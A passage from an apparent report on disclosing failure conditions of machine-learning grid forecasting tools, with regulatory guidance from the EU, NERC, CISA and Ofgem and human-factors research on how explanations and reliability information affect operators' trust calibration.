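TenneT has been more open about GridOptions, since its own staff co-wrote the papers that disclose the tool's limits. It built the tool for its own control room, so it loses no sales by admitting a weakness. A trainer would still need to know how large the tool's errors are under different conditions, but TenneT can't disclose that until someone has measured it.

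Trainers can learn from the code of open-source forecasting software what it does when data are missing. OpenSTEF, which began at the Dutch distribution company Alliander, forecasts load and local generation on parts of a grid. Version 3 checks whether a meter's readings have stopped changing and whether enough data have arrived. If there are too few data for a normal forecast, it can substitute the load pattern of the most extreme day on record and label the result as substituted. Because the code is public, a trainer can warn operators that the substitute is deliberately extreme. A planner checking for possible overloads may want that, but a dispatcher who mistakes it for an ordinary forecast could commit far too much generation. OpenSTEF has no single training period to disclose, because each company trains it on its own data.

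Google DeepMind's GraphCast, one of the machine-learned weather models that underestimated record heat, is another open product. DeepMind released several versions and gave the training years for each. It trained the main version on weather from 1979 to 2017. It trained an operational version further on more recent data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and that version needs no rainfall data as input. These details cover the checklist's lines on training period, inputs and version.

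Outside researchers were able to find GraphCast's weakness on record-breaking weather because DeepMind had published the model. Publishing a model can partly make up for an incomplete list of its failures, if someone has the time and skill to test the model. Few utilities could test every tool they buy, and with a closed commercial product they can test only the forecasts they receive.

The model card for version 1.0 of the single-forecast AIFS, ECMWF's own machine-learned model, lists three known limitations. The forecasts become more blurred further ahead, are less accurate in the stratosphere, and underestimate the strength of some high-impact systems, such as tropical cyclones.

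A trainer can use two of the card's three limitations almost unchanged. Operators should expect AIFS to underestimate a hurricane's strongest winds. They should also know that blurring affects the predicted timing of wind power. A model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the likely outcomes, so if a front could arrive at 6 a.m. or 9 a.m., it predicts a gradual rise in wind instead of a sudden one. The third limitation has little direct relevance to load forecasts. The card doesn't quantify any of the three, so operators can learn from it when to be careful but not how much reserve to add.

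### Fuller records from weather centres and grid operators

ECMWF goes further for its conventional weather model, publishing a list of known forecasting issues as well as a guide for forecast users. One long-documented problem is with winter showers that form over the sea. The model calculated this kind of rain and snow separately for each column of air and didn't carry it along with the wind, so it dropped too much at the coast and too little inland. ECMWF identifies conditions a forecaster can recognise, the direction of the error and its cause. A solar forecaster working inland could infer that unpredicted snow may be covering panels.

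Grid operators also publish some of their own failures. Smith and Kimmel, for example, listed PJM's worst forecasting days in January 2026. ERCOT publishes the hourly forecasts of its competing load models side by side, so anyone can save them, compare them with the actual load and see which model did worst in a cold snap.

Unlike commercial vendors, ECMWF and PJM don't risk losing customers by admitting a poor forecast, because ECMWF is an intergovernmental body and PJM has no rival running the same grid. These few examples can't show how much vendors in general disclose, but they do show that a forecaster can publish its failures without publishing everything about its methods.

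### What NERC asks of vendors

In the white paper that recommends warnings for out-of-range inputs, NERC also advises vendors to share faults openly, define their products' limits and market them honestly. NERC found that some marketing had overstated the use of machine learning.

Sharing fault reports matters because rare failures are much easier to spot across many customers. If a fault appears once every five years in each control room, a single operator may never connect two cases, while a vendor serving 20 control rooms would see about four a year.

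When vendors overstate their use of machine learning, trainers can end up teaching the wrong lesson. If a product is really an optimiser with fixed rules, a trainer who believed the marketing might spend the hour on training data that don't exist. It's worth asking the vendor which numbers on the screen come from a learned model and which come from equations or rules.

The white paper is advice, and NERC's mandatory standards apply to grid companies, not to their suppliers, though they can still affect suppliers through procurement. One standard, CIP-013, requires grid companies to have a supply-chain risk plan that addresses how vendors will disclose known security vulnerabilities, so a vendor may have to disclose them under its contract. No equivalent standard covers known forecast failures, so a vendor may not have to tell customers that its load forecast runs 10% low in freezing rain.

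### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require the makers of "high-risk" systems, which do not include every grid tool, to supply instructions for use to the organisations that deploy them. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The new start date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator, AKOS. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, so this is the relevant date for electricity.

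The duty covers an AI system only if its maker intends it as a safety component in running the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that such systems are treated as high-risk because their failure could endanger people's lives and health and seriously disrupt society and the economy. One of its examples, from digital infrastructure, is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

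The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the test for infrastructure "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. An ordinary day-ahead load forecast would probably not count as high-risk, since its main purpose is planning. A tool that detects an approaching voltage collapse and disconnects load to stop it has a much clearer safety function. Many advisory tools fall between these two, and whether they count as high-risk may depend on how the maker describes their intended use.

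For a system that does qualify, Article 13 of the Act sets out what the instructions must contain. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which uses the text as amended in July 2026, includes the system's purpose, accuracy, capabilities and limitations in its summary of the requirements. The wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", including the level of accuracy against which the maker tested the system and the known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. This is close to a legal duty to disclose known failure conditions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* states that the aim is to help the deploying organisation understand the system's strengths and limitations.

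Other parts of the checklist are weaker. The maker has to give specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training data only "when appropriate". The article mentions performance for particular groups of people, which suits a hiring tool, but not performance during storms or maintenance outages. On versions, the German electrical engineering association VDE lists maintenance and changes that the maker has planned in advance, so an unplanned retraining after a bad winter might not appear. A vendor could comply by giving an overall accuracy figure and a sentence warning that extreme weather may reduce it, but operators would learn very little from that.

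Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design, so some control rooms may use older tools without such instructions for years. Vendors must also give the instructions only to customers and have no general duty to publish them. Even if every vendor obeys the law, the public could still lack this information after December 2027.

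### Official advice in the United States and Britain

Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector, and they expect standards to lag behind adoption. There is advice, however, some of it quite specific. The main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security agency and partners in five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and software that monitor and control physical equipment.

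CISA and its partners tell infrastructure companies to "demand transparency" from vendors. Companies should negotiate contracts that give them explicit details of a product's AI features, ask for a list of its software components, and specify when they can switch the AI off. Vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For an advisory tool, this means prompt notice of a new failure condition. This requires more than a one-off manual because it covers problems the vendor discovers after the sale.

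The guidance is mainly about security, so it asks for items such as a list of software components. That list can show that a product contains a library with a known vulnerability, but not that its forecasts are too low in cold weather. The agencies give an invented example of a company buying an AI tool to predict generator failures. The company wants warnings 30 days ahead and 25% less downtime, but asks only that false alarms be "rare". A trainer would want a false-alarm rate, with separate rates for hot days and for days when a sensor has failed.

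Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, addresses *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) to AI developers as well as energy companies. It recommends that users have access to information about where a product uses AI, how it can fail, what controls it needs and how to spot misleading results. Ofgem recognises that users may have little say in a product's design and depend heavily on what the developer tells them. For forecasts, it suggests comparing AI with traditional models and perhaps using AI only in specific conditions. To choose those conditions sensibly, a company needs to know the forecast error in each.

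Ofgem "encourages" the industry to adopt all of this as good practice, but the licences of British energy companies are binding. A company that breaches its licence because of AI is still responsible, and Ofgem can impose a penalty of up to 10% of its turnover. The vendor usually holds no such licence, so the company carries the regulatory risk of a failure that only the vendor may know about. This gives the company a strong reason to put the checklist in the contract.

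The table shows how much of the checklist each source covers. The European column applies only to high-risk systems, starting on 2 December 2027, and the other two columns contain advice.

| | EU AI Act, Article 13 | CISA | Ofgem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training period and region | Information on training data, when appropriate | Not among its demands on vendors | Explain how the system was trained |
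| Required inputs | Input specifications, when appropriate | Not among its demands on vendors | Explain the sources of data |
| Error by condition | Accuracy, and circumstances that could affect it | Not among its demands on vendors | Understand accuracy and biases |
| Missing inputs | Only as part of robustness | A way back to conventional or manual control | Controls for possible failures |
| Known failure conditions | Known and foreseeable circumstances | Notice of signs of improper advice | Information on how the product can fail |
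| Version history | Changes planned in advance | List of software components | Version records for training data |

None of the three calls for error figures by weather, season or topology. A trainer who wants them will have to negotiate for them.

### Why vendors hold back, and what customers can reply

A customer doesn't need to know a vendor's methods to use its tool safely. The vendor may want to keep those methods secret, because its choice of inputs or the way it combines models may be what makes its forecast better than a rival's. But it can warn customers that the forecast is usually too low when freezing rain is expected while revealing almost nothing about the algorithm. Ofgem similarly holds that transparency doesn't necessarily require a company to disclose proprietary code or data.

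Some secrecy about failures may still be reasonable. If energy traders knew that a grid operator's forecast always ran high after snow, they could profit from it, possibly at customers' expense. An attacker who knew when a security tool was weakest could wait for those conditions. These are reasons to give the information to customers in confidence, which would still let a trainer teach it, but not to withhold it from the operators who use the tool.

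The vendor may also say that performance depends on the site, which is largely true. Stewart and colleagues note that models need tuning to the place where they run, and a wind forecast tested in Texas may do badly among Norwegian mountains. A single worldwide error figure would therefore mislead nearly everyone. The vendor could instead publish results for a few named test sites, with the conditions at each, and run the same tests on the customer's own data before the tool goes live. It can publish the test method even when the results are private. If it has no results for ice at any site, it can disclose that too, so the trainer knows that ice lies outside the operating envelope.

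Liability is a harder objection. A vendor's lawyers may worry that a published error figure will be treated as a promise, or that a list of known failures will help a customer sue. A contract can deal with part of this by separating tested performance from guaranteed performance, and Ofgem recommends that contracts state clearly who bears which legal responsibility. Saying nothing is also risky, because a customer may have a stronger complaint if the vendor knew about a failure and didn't mention it. In the dispute between ERCOT and its supplier Itron over the double-counted holidays, a shared record of what had changed and which cases each side had tested would have narrowed the argument.

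Honest vendors can also lose sales by disclosing failures. Suppose that, of the two invented forecasts with storm-day errors of 10% and 14%, only the first vendor publishes its storm error. Buyers see that 10% next to a rival that shows only an attractive yearly average, and they may well choose the worse product. A utility can prevent this by requiring every bidder to fill in the same checklist for the same test days. The first vendor then gains by answering, and leaving a line blank counts against a bidder.

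Disclosure may also help vendors win over experts. ERCOT observes that power-system specialists can be hesitant to trust a model when they can't see how it reaches its results, especially where reliability is crucial. It proposes techniques that explain a model's outputs, such as showing which inputs contributed most to a prediction. These could help, but they provide different information from the checklist. For example, an operator could see from a chart that temperature drove today's forecast, but not how often the model has been wrong at that temperature.

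Large grid operators can insist on all this more easily than small utilities. According to Stewart and colleagues, smaller companies often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed, and they can't try several to find the best one. Small utilities might do better by asking together. Rural electricity cooperatives in the United States already share some technology. For example, Dairyland Power Cooperative built a generative AI platform and offers it to others. A group of cooperatives could send a vendor one checklist and share the answers, if the contract lets them. If a vendor still refuses, a utility can look for failure conditions in its own records of past forecasts, though it will miss any that only other customers have encountered.

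## Does explaining why a tool errs improve trust calibration?

Suppose a vendor completes the checklist and a trainer learns that the wind forecast fails in freezing drizzle because the model has no input for ice. The trainer would naturally explain this to the operators. They might then rely on the forecast less on icy nights, or they might just feel more comfortable with it every night. Psychologists have studied such explanations for more than twenty years, mostly with students and other volunteers.

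### The camouflaged soldier

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of this question. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at pictures of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and judged whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its own answer.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier experiments with the same kind of task. Each student saw about 200 slides, about half of which contained a soldier, for roughly three quarters of a second per slide. The researchers told the students that a computer routine scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. The screen then showed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

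In the 2003 studies, the students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew why it might err trusted and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

One possible reason is that an error with no known cause could happen again at any time, so it lowers trust in every later answer. Once people learn that a contrast detector can mistake a shaded bush for a man (an invented example), that error looks like a quirk with clear limits. This is sensible if the detector errs mainly on bushes and people can see the bushes. But if the detector is poor in general, they will excuse errors that should have lowered their trust. Similarly, operators who know that a wind model has no input for ice might blame ice for every bad winter forecast,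 including those with another cause.

The explanation in these studies covered the aid in general rather than any particular slide, and the participants were students who weren't trained to spot soldiers.

### Why more trust is not better calibration

Imagine a tool that recommends each afternoon whether to warm up one more plant for the evening peak. An operator follows its advice 60% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. After an explanation, the operator follows it 85% of the time in both cases. The operator trusts the tool more but has learned nothing about when to follow it. Moving to 85% when the tool is right and 40% when it is wrong would be calibration. The difference between these two rates gives a simple measure:

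gap = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

The advice is either yes or no, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, and we can calculate how often the operator decides correctly. In the table, where all figures are invented, the tool is right on 90% of ordinary evenings and 40% of icy ones. The operator follows right advice at the same rate on both kinds of evening, and the same is true of wrong advice.

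| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Gap | Right decisions, ordinary evenings | Right decisions, icy evenings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the explanation | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 58% | 48% |
| More trust only | 85% | 85% | 0 points | 78% | 43% |
| Better calibration | 85% | 40% | 45 points | 82.5% | 70% |

More trust alone improves the operator's decisions on ordinary evenings, because the operator had been rejecting a good tool too often, but it worsens them on icy evenings. Since most evenings are ordinary, a yearly count of right decisions would make the explanation look successful.

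One weakness of the gap as a measure is that a gap of zero is sometimes fine. When a tool is nearly always right and people have no way to spot its errors, the best policy is to always follow it. Researchers therefore also need to look at how often people follow the tool overall and how often it is right.

The other weakness is that people can have a large gap without knowing anything about the tool. Someone who never looks at its advice, but makes the right yes-or-no decision 80% of the time, will agree with 80% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, a gap of 60 points. In one experiment reported by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2001, students made an error on 13% of the slides where the aid was right and 27% of those where it was wrong. They agreed with 87% of the aid's right answers and 27% of its wrong ones, also a gap of 60 points. Much of that gap may reflect what the students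 could see for themselves.

Researchers can test what an explanation adds by giving it to a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups' gaps on the same cases. The rise in trust and reliance in the 2003 studies could fit either of the last two rows of the table. The middle row is more likely, because trust rose even when it was unwarranted.

### Telling people how reliable a tool is

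A trainer could give operators an accuracy figure without explaining why the tool errs. Dzindolet and colleagues did this in the experiment with the 60-point gap, telling students that the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The figure made no apparent difference to the students' over-reliance. Whatever the aid's accuracy, students were more likely to make an error by following it when it was wrong than by rejecting it when it was right. The researchers gave the figure early on and suggest that feedback after every slide might have worked better.

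Disclosing reliability worked better in experiments by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, published in 2009. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises them for the Canadian defence research agency. Participants in the laboratory used a simulated device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the soldier's gun sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

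Participants found it hard to estimate the device's reliability themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate. The figure was again about the tool in general, and it came with no explanation of why the device failed.

Wang and colleagues measured reliance with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells enemies from friends) from response bias (how ready the person is to treat a target as an enemy). A simple count of errors mixes the two together. If researchers know the mix of targets and how harmful each kind of error is, they can calculate the best response bias and compare it with the bias people actually show.

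In an invented example, every target is either a friend or an enemy, and 80% of those that don't reply are enemies, which is odds of four to one. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally serious errors, a soldier should hold fire only when what they see favours "friend" by more than four to one. If the figure is 67%, evidence of just over two to one is enough. Soldiers who don't know the figure can't set this threshold correctly, even if they understand perfectly why transponders fail. Dispatchers are in a similar position, since they should need much stronger evidence to overrule a tool that is right 19 times in 20 than one that is right two times in three.

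It isn't clear why the two results on disclosed reliability conflict, but the Canadian figure may have been easier to use. With the combat device, the main doubt is about one signal, the missing reply, so people know when the figure matters. The students' figure applied to every slide, so they had no reason to treat one answer differently from another. If so, telling an operator "when this warning appears, it is right two times in three" would help more than giving a single accuracy figure for the whole product.

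How a tool displays its reliability also matters. Bryant reports a further experiment in which participants told friend from enemy better when a symbol on the display faded and broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined the device's answer with its reliability instead of showing them separately.

In another of the Canadian experiments, changing how people activated the device and the form of its feedback affected their trust but generally not their reliance. So if questionnaire scores for trust rise after a lesson, trainers can't assume that operators will behave differently. The trust questionnaire at TenneT has the same limitation.

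In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. Those who saw the display had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

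This is probably the closest parallel to a control room, because the pilots were experts using a learned model under time pressure. But the result depends on the confidence display being informative. A load forecast's error band can stay narrow in a record storm, which would leave operators who trusted it worse off.

People can still prefer their own judgment after learning that a tool is more accurate. In another set of experiments in the 2001 report, students answered each slide before seeing the aid's answer. Afterwards, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. The students could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten random slides, and chose whether to use their own answers or the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid was far better, 81% chose their own.

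In two studies with much the same task, Dzindolet and colleagues found over-reliance when the aid answered first and under-reliance when the students answered first. The comparison is imperfect because one study counted errors slide by slide and the other recorded a single choice at the end. But it suggests that a trainer should ask whether operators see the tool's answer before forming their own. A day-ahead load forecast usually arrives before the dispatcher has formed a view of tomorrow's peak. An experienced operator facing an overloaded line may already have a switching plan in mind before opening the tool, and may be more inclined to reject its advice.

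Feedback on people's trust may not add much. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested such feedback together with a more transparent design, which showed more of the basis for the tool's advice. Greater transparency was beneficial, but the feedback did not help people use the automation more accurately, with or without the added transparency.

### Errors that look easy to avoid

Some errors damage trust more than others. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues (2006) ran two experiments in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. For some participants the aid erred only on difficult trials, while for others it also erred on easy ones, where people could see the right answer for themselves. Those who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they needed it most, and performed worse overall. Whether the aid had missed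 a target or raised a false alarm made little difference.

The participants seem to have assumed that a tool that fails at something easy can't do something hard. That is reasonable for people, but machine-learning tools often fail at different tasks than people do. An operator who sees ice everywhere outside may think that any sensible forecast would have allowed for it. If the tool's forecast didn't, the operator could wrongly reject its forecasts when several fronts cross the region, even though it might then predict wind output far better than the operator.

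An explanation might prevent this by identifying the specific cause of the error. If operators know that the model has no input for ice, they have less reason to distrust its forecast for the fronts because of its error on the icy night. Madhavan and colleagues suggested that information about an aid's limitations would help people compare its accuracy with their own, but they didn't test this.

An explanation might also have helped at RC West before the Wyoming blackout, when repeated failures to solve had weakened confidence in a calculation that turned out to be right. If staff had known why the earlier cases failed, they could have judged whether the same cause affected a case that did solve. Dzindolet and colleagues cite experiments by James Bliss and colleagues (1995) on people who ignored alarms after earlier false ones. Publicising the alarm's trustworthiness made people less likely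 to ignore it. But like the explanation in the soldier studies, this increased people's reliance on the alarm, which is an improvement only if the alarm is reliable enough to justify it.

### Explanations of a single answer

Many newer tools produce an explanation with each answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of these explanations on 308 people answering difficult factual questions. Each participant saw responses from a fictional language model, Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

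Theta's explanations made people rely more on its answers, both right and wrong. This resembles the Dzindolet result, although the students there had learned why an aid might be wrong, while Theta's explanations gave reasons why its answer was right. Such reasons can be fluent and detailed even when the answer is wrong. People who saw an explanation were also more confident in their final answer and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which in a control room might be the call to the meteorologist.

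Links to sources led people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, as a trainer would want, though they increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this finding is weaker. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had not been added deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

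Whether an explanation helps may depend on how easily people can check the answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, summarises earlier research on people as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

Some tools' answers are far easier for operators to check than others. If a tool recommends opening a switch, a conventional power-flow program can calculate the resulting flows in seconds, provided the network model is correct. Operators can't check a forecast of tomorrow's peak load until tomorrow, but they can sometimes check its assumptions. For example, it takes a minute to check "This forecast assumes that schools are open" against the morning's closures. "Temperature added 3 GW to this forecast" is harder to use because, even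 if it is true, the operator has no easy way to tell whether 3 GW was the right amount. ERCOT has proposed charts of which inputs contributed most, but such charts mostly contain statements of this second kind. They would be more useful if they also showed each input's value next to the latest measurement. The operator could then see that the model was using 20°F when thermometers showed 15°F.

*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people can feel they understand a subject well after fluent help from a language model, even when they have learned very little. So trainers shouldn't judge an explanation by asking operators whether it was clear. The same summary reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But it can also lead people to rely on an aid too little. In the soldier task, most of the students who answered first rejected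 an aid that was better than they were.

### What carries over to grid operators

Understanding a tool seems to matter a great deal to professionals who use it for years. Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson (2018) studied experienced rail signallers at four signalling centres where software sets train routes automatically. They observed the signallers for 90 minutes and compared what the signallers did with their answers to a questionnaire on trust. Understanding of the automation emerged as the strongest part of the signallers' trust, whereas laboratory studies had usually found reliability and competence to be the most important.

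Signallers have much in common with grid operators, but this study can't show whether explanations improve trust calibration. The researchers observed existing differences between signallers and did not give anyone an explanation. Signallers who trusted the automation may have learned more about it because they used it more. The study also didn't measure how often signallers followed the software when it was right and when it was wrong, so the difference between those two rates can't be calculated.

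Expertise doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy in which an automated aid gave pilots a poor flight plan. Many of these pilots explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had not seen the aid's plan. But experts can use an explanation that would mean little to a student. An operator told that a model has no input for topology can work out which planned outages will matter, while a student would need a list of those outages.

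Operators also see how their decisions turn out, which should help them learn a tool's limits without any explanation, but outcomes can mislead them too. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75 people had to recognise images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they answered, saw an automated recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust in the aid. Overall, people trusted more reliable aids more. But when the aid was wrong, their trust fell further if their final answer was also wrong. When the aid was right, their trust rose more if their first answer had been wrong.

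The same forecast error could therefore affect operators' trust very differently depending on luck. If PJM's generators had run as planned in Winter Storm Elliott, the dispatchers might have lost much less trust in a forecast that was just as wrong. Operators also don't find out how well a switching plan they rejected would have worked unless someone simulates it afterwards.

In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), people trusted the aid less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. A wind forecast that fails in ice may make its last such error in March. By November, operators have seen months of good forecasts that don't show how the tool performs in ice, and their trust may be at its highest just before the first icy night. Explaining the failure in autumn might therefore do more good than explaining it in spring, when everyone still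 remembers it.

People can keep using or avoiding automation out of habit even after their trust in it changes. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, controlling each part by hand or leaving it to the automation. Participants rarely changed their choice within a session, even after a failure. If grid operators behave similarly, explaining why a tool errs may have more effect when the tool is introduced than after they are used to relying on it or ignoring it.

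Lee and Moray's participants used the automation for a total of six hours, whereas a dispatcher may use the same forecasting product for ten years. The vendor will change the model over that time, and an explanation that was once correct can become harmful. If an update adds an input for ice, operators who still discount the forecast in freezing drizzle will rely on it too little because of what their trainer taught them.

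## Does teaching people where a tool fails change what they do?

A lesson can teach operators to expect a wind forecast to be far too high when the weather report shows freezing drizzle. Operators who learn only why the forecast fails in freezing drizzle still have to work out when to doubt it. Several research teams have tested lessons that name the condition, with air traffic controllers, government staff, students and people recruited online, but not with grid operators.

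Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman gave such lessons a theoretical basis in 1998. They treated trust in a decision aid as an estimate of the probability that the aid is right, given what the user knows about the present situation. If c stands for a condition, such as an icy evening, the tool's overall accuracy is an average over conditions:

P(right) = Σ P(c) × P(right | c)

The invented tool that recommends whether to warm up another plant is right on 90% of ordinary evenings and 40% of icy ones. If one evening in ten is icy, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. An operator who knows only the overall accuracy will trust the tool slightly too little on ordinary evenings and far too much on icy ones.

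### Air traffic controllers and storm routes

Of the professions in these experiments, air traffic control is the closest to grid operation. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, had controllers use an automated tool to help them spot aircraft on course to come too close together. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group learned this in a short briefing beforehand.

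As intended, the briefing led controllers to trust the tool less in the scenarios where it was weaker, but their overall performance was no better than the other group's. They reported more of the real conflicts and also more conflicts that didn't exist.

In signal detection terms, this is a shift in response bias. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of real conflicts reported) − z(share of safe pairs reported)

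where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose there are 20 real conflicts and 60 pairs of aircraft that will stay safely apart. One controller reports 14 of the conflicts and raises 6 false alarms, while another reports 16 and raises 10. Both have a d′ of about 1.8, so they are equally good at telling the two apart, and the second is just readier to report a conflict. (These figures are invented.)

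Such a shift may still be useful where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as in a control room when the grid is short of power. But a company could get the same effect by telling operators to be more cautious, without teaching them anything about the tool.

Masalonis also found that the briefed controllers reported accepting the tool's judgments without question more often than the other group did, which was usually the right thing to do. This acceptance was associated with trust in the tool only in the other group. The briefed controllers may have decided based on the situation, and the others based on a general feeling about the tool, but this interpretation relies on the controllers' own reports.

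In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied where people look as well as whether they notice failures. Trust ratings and counts of correct decisions would not reveal a change in what people look at. For a dispatcher, the useful effect of a lesson might be one extra look at the weather report before accepting the forecast.

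Masalonis later helped run a more detailed experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) asked 16 staff with no experience of the job to reroute aircraft around storms. Each scenario had five flights and a four-minute limit. For each flight, participants looked for the best of six alternative routes, judged by weather, congestion and delay. Inspecting a route took three seconds, so they couldn't comfortably inspect them all.

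In most scenarios a tool recommended one or three routes for each flight, using either algorithm X or algorithm Y. X was reliable for eastbound flights and Y for westbound ones, and participants could see the algorithm and the direction before they started. When a reliable tool recommended a single route, it picked the best one for four of the five flights. An unreliable tool never recommended the best route.

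All 16 people knew that the tool's reliability varied between scenarios, but only eight learned the rule for telling when it was reliable, from three extra slides and a reference card. Both groups practised, and after every scenario they saw how their own choices and the tool's recommendations had scored. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of knowing when the tool fails from the effect of knowing that it can fail.

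Woroch and colleagues varied the workload by adding other tasks, such as sorting messages. The two groups scored about the same when there were few of these tasks, but those who knew the rule scored higher when there were many (p = 0.010, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 100 if the lesson had no effect). Across all the scenarios with the tool, the difference was not significant (p = 0.089), but with eight people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect.

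Woroch and colleagues explain that people with enough time could compare the routes themselves, whereas busy people had to decide quickly whether to accept the tool's suggestion. That is encouraging for control rooms, where a storm makes both the forecast less reliable and operators busier. But the gain was small, less than 300 points out of a nominal 5,000.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from better calibration. If it did, the trained group's advantage should depend on whether the tool was reliable, but Woroch and colleagues report no significant effect of this kind in the scores. The trained group did report relying on the tool more when it was reliable than when it wasn't, by a wider margin than the other group.

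### Learning a model's weak spots from examples

The controllers and the FAA staff were told the failure condition outright. In a different kind of lesson, people work through examples and infer the rule. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with people recruited online, who could answer each question about a Wikipedia passage themselves or let an AI answer it.

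The researchers built a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The lesson had nine examples. After answering each one, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, followed by two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic. They then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI, and could reread their rules during the test.

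Of the 50 people who took this lesson, 25 wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a comparison group, whose lesson highlighted important words but had no contrasting examples or topic words, 14 of 50 wrote accurate rules.

The test had 15 questions, of which the AI could answer seven. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one:

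| | Lesson, all 50 | Lesson, accurate rules | Lesson, other rules | No lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 | 57.8 |
| Questions answered themselves | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 | 57.6 |

Overall, the lesson made no difference. Among people who took it, those who found accurate rules scored nine points higher than the rest. But the rules may not explain the gap, because people were not randomly assigned to find them. Careful readers may be better both at finding a rule and at answering questions about a passage.

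The middle row is more worrying. On the questions they left to the AI, people with accurate rules scored 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7 points. Choosing those questions at random would have given them about 46.7, the AI's score on its own. They had written down where the AI always failed and could look at their notes, but they still gave it questions it was bound to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues remark that people often didn't follow their own advice.

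However, the comparison put the lesson at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The lesson roughly made up for not seeing the answer, so it did teach people something. Grid operators see the forecast before they decide whether to rely on it, so the useful question for them is what a lesson adds when they can already see the forecast.

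Two years later, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested this with real AI models whose answers everyone could see (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023). Their program looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model then describes each group. In the lesson, people try one case from each group, find out whether they and the AI were right, and read the group's description and advice. They then repeat the cases they got wrong.

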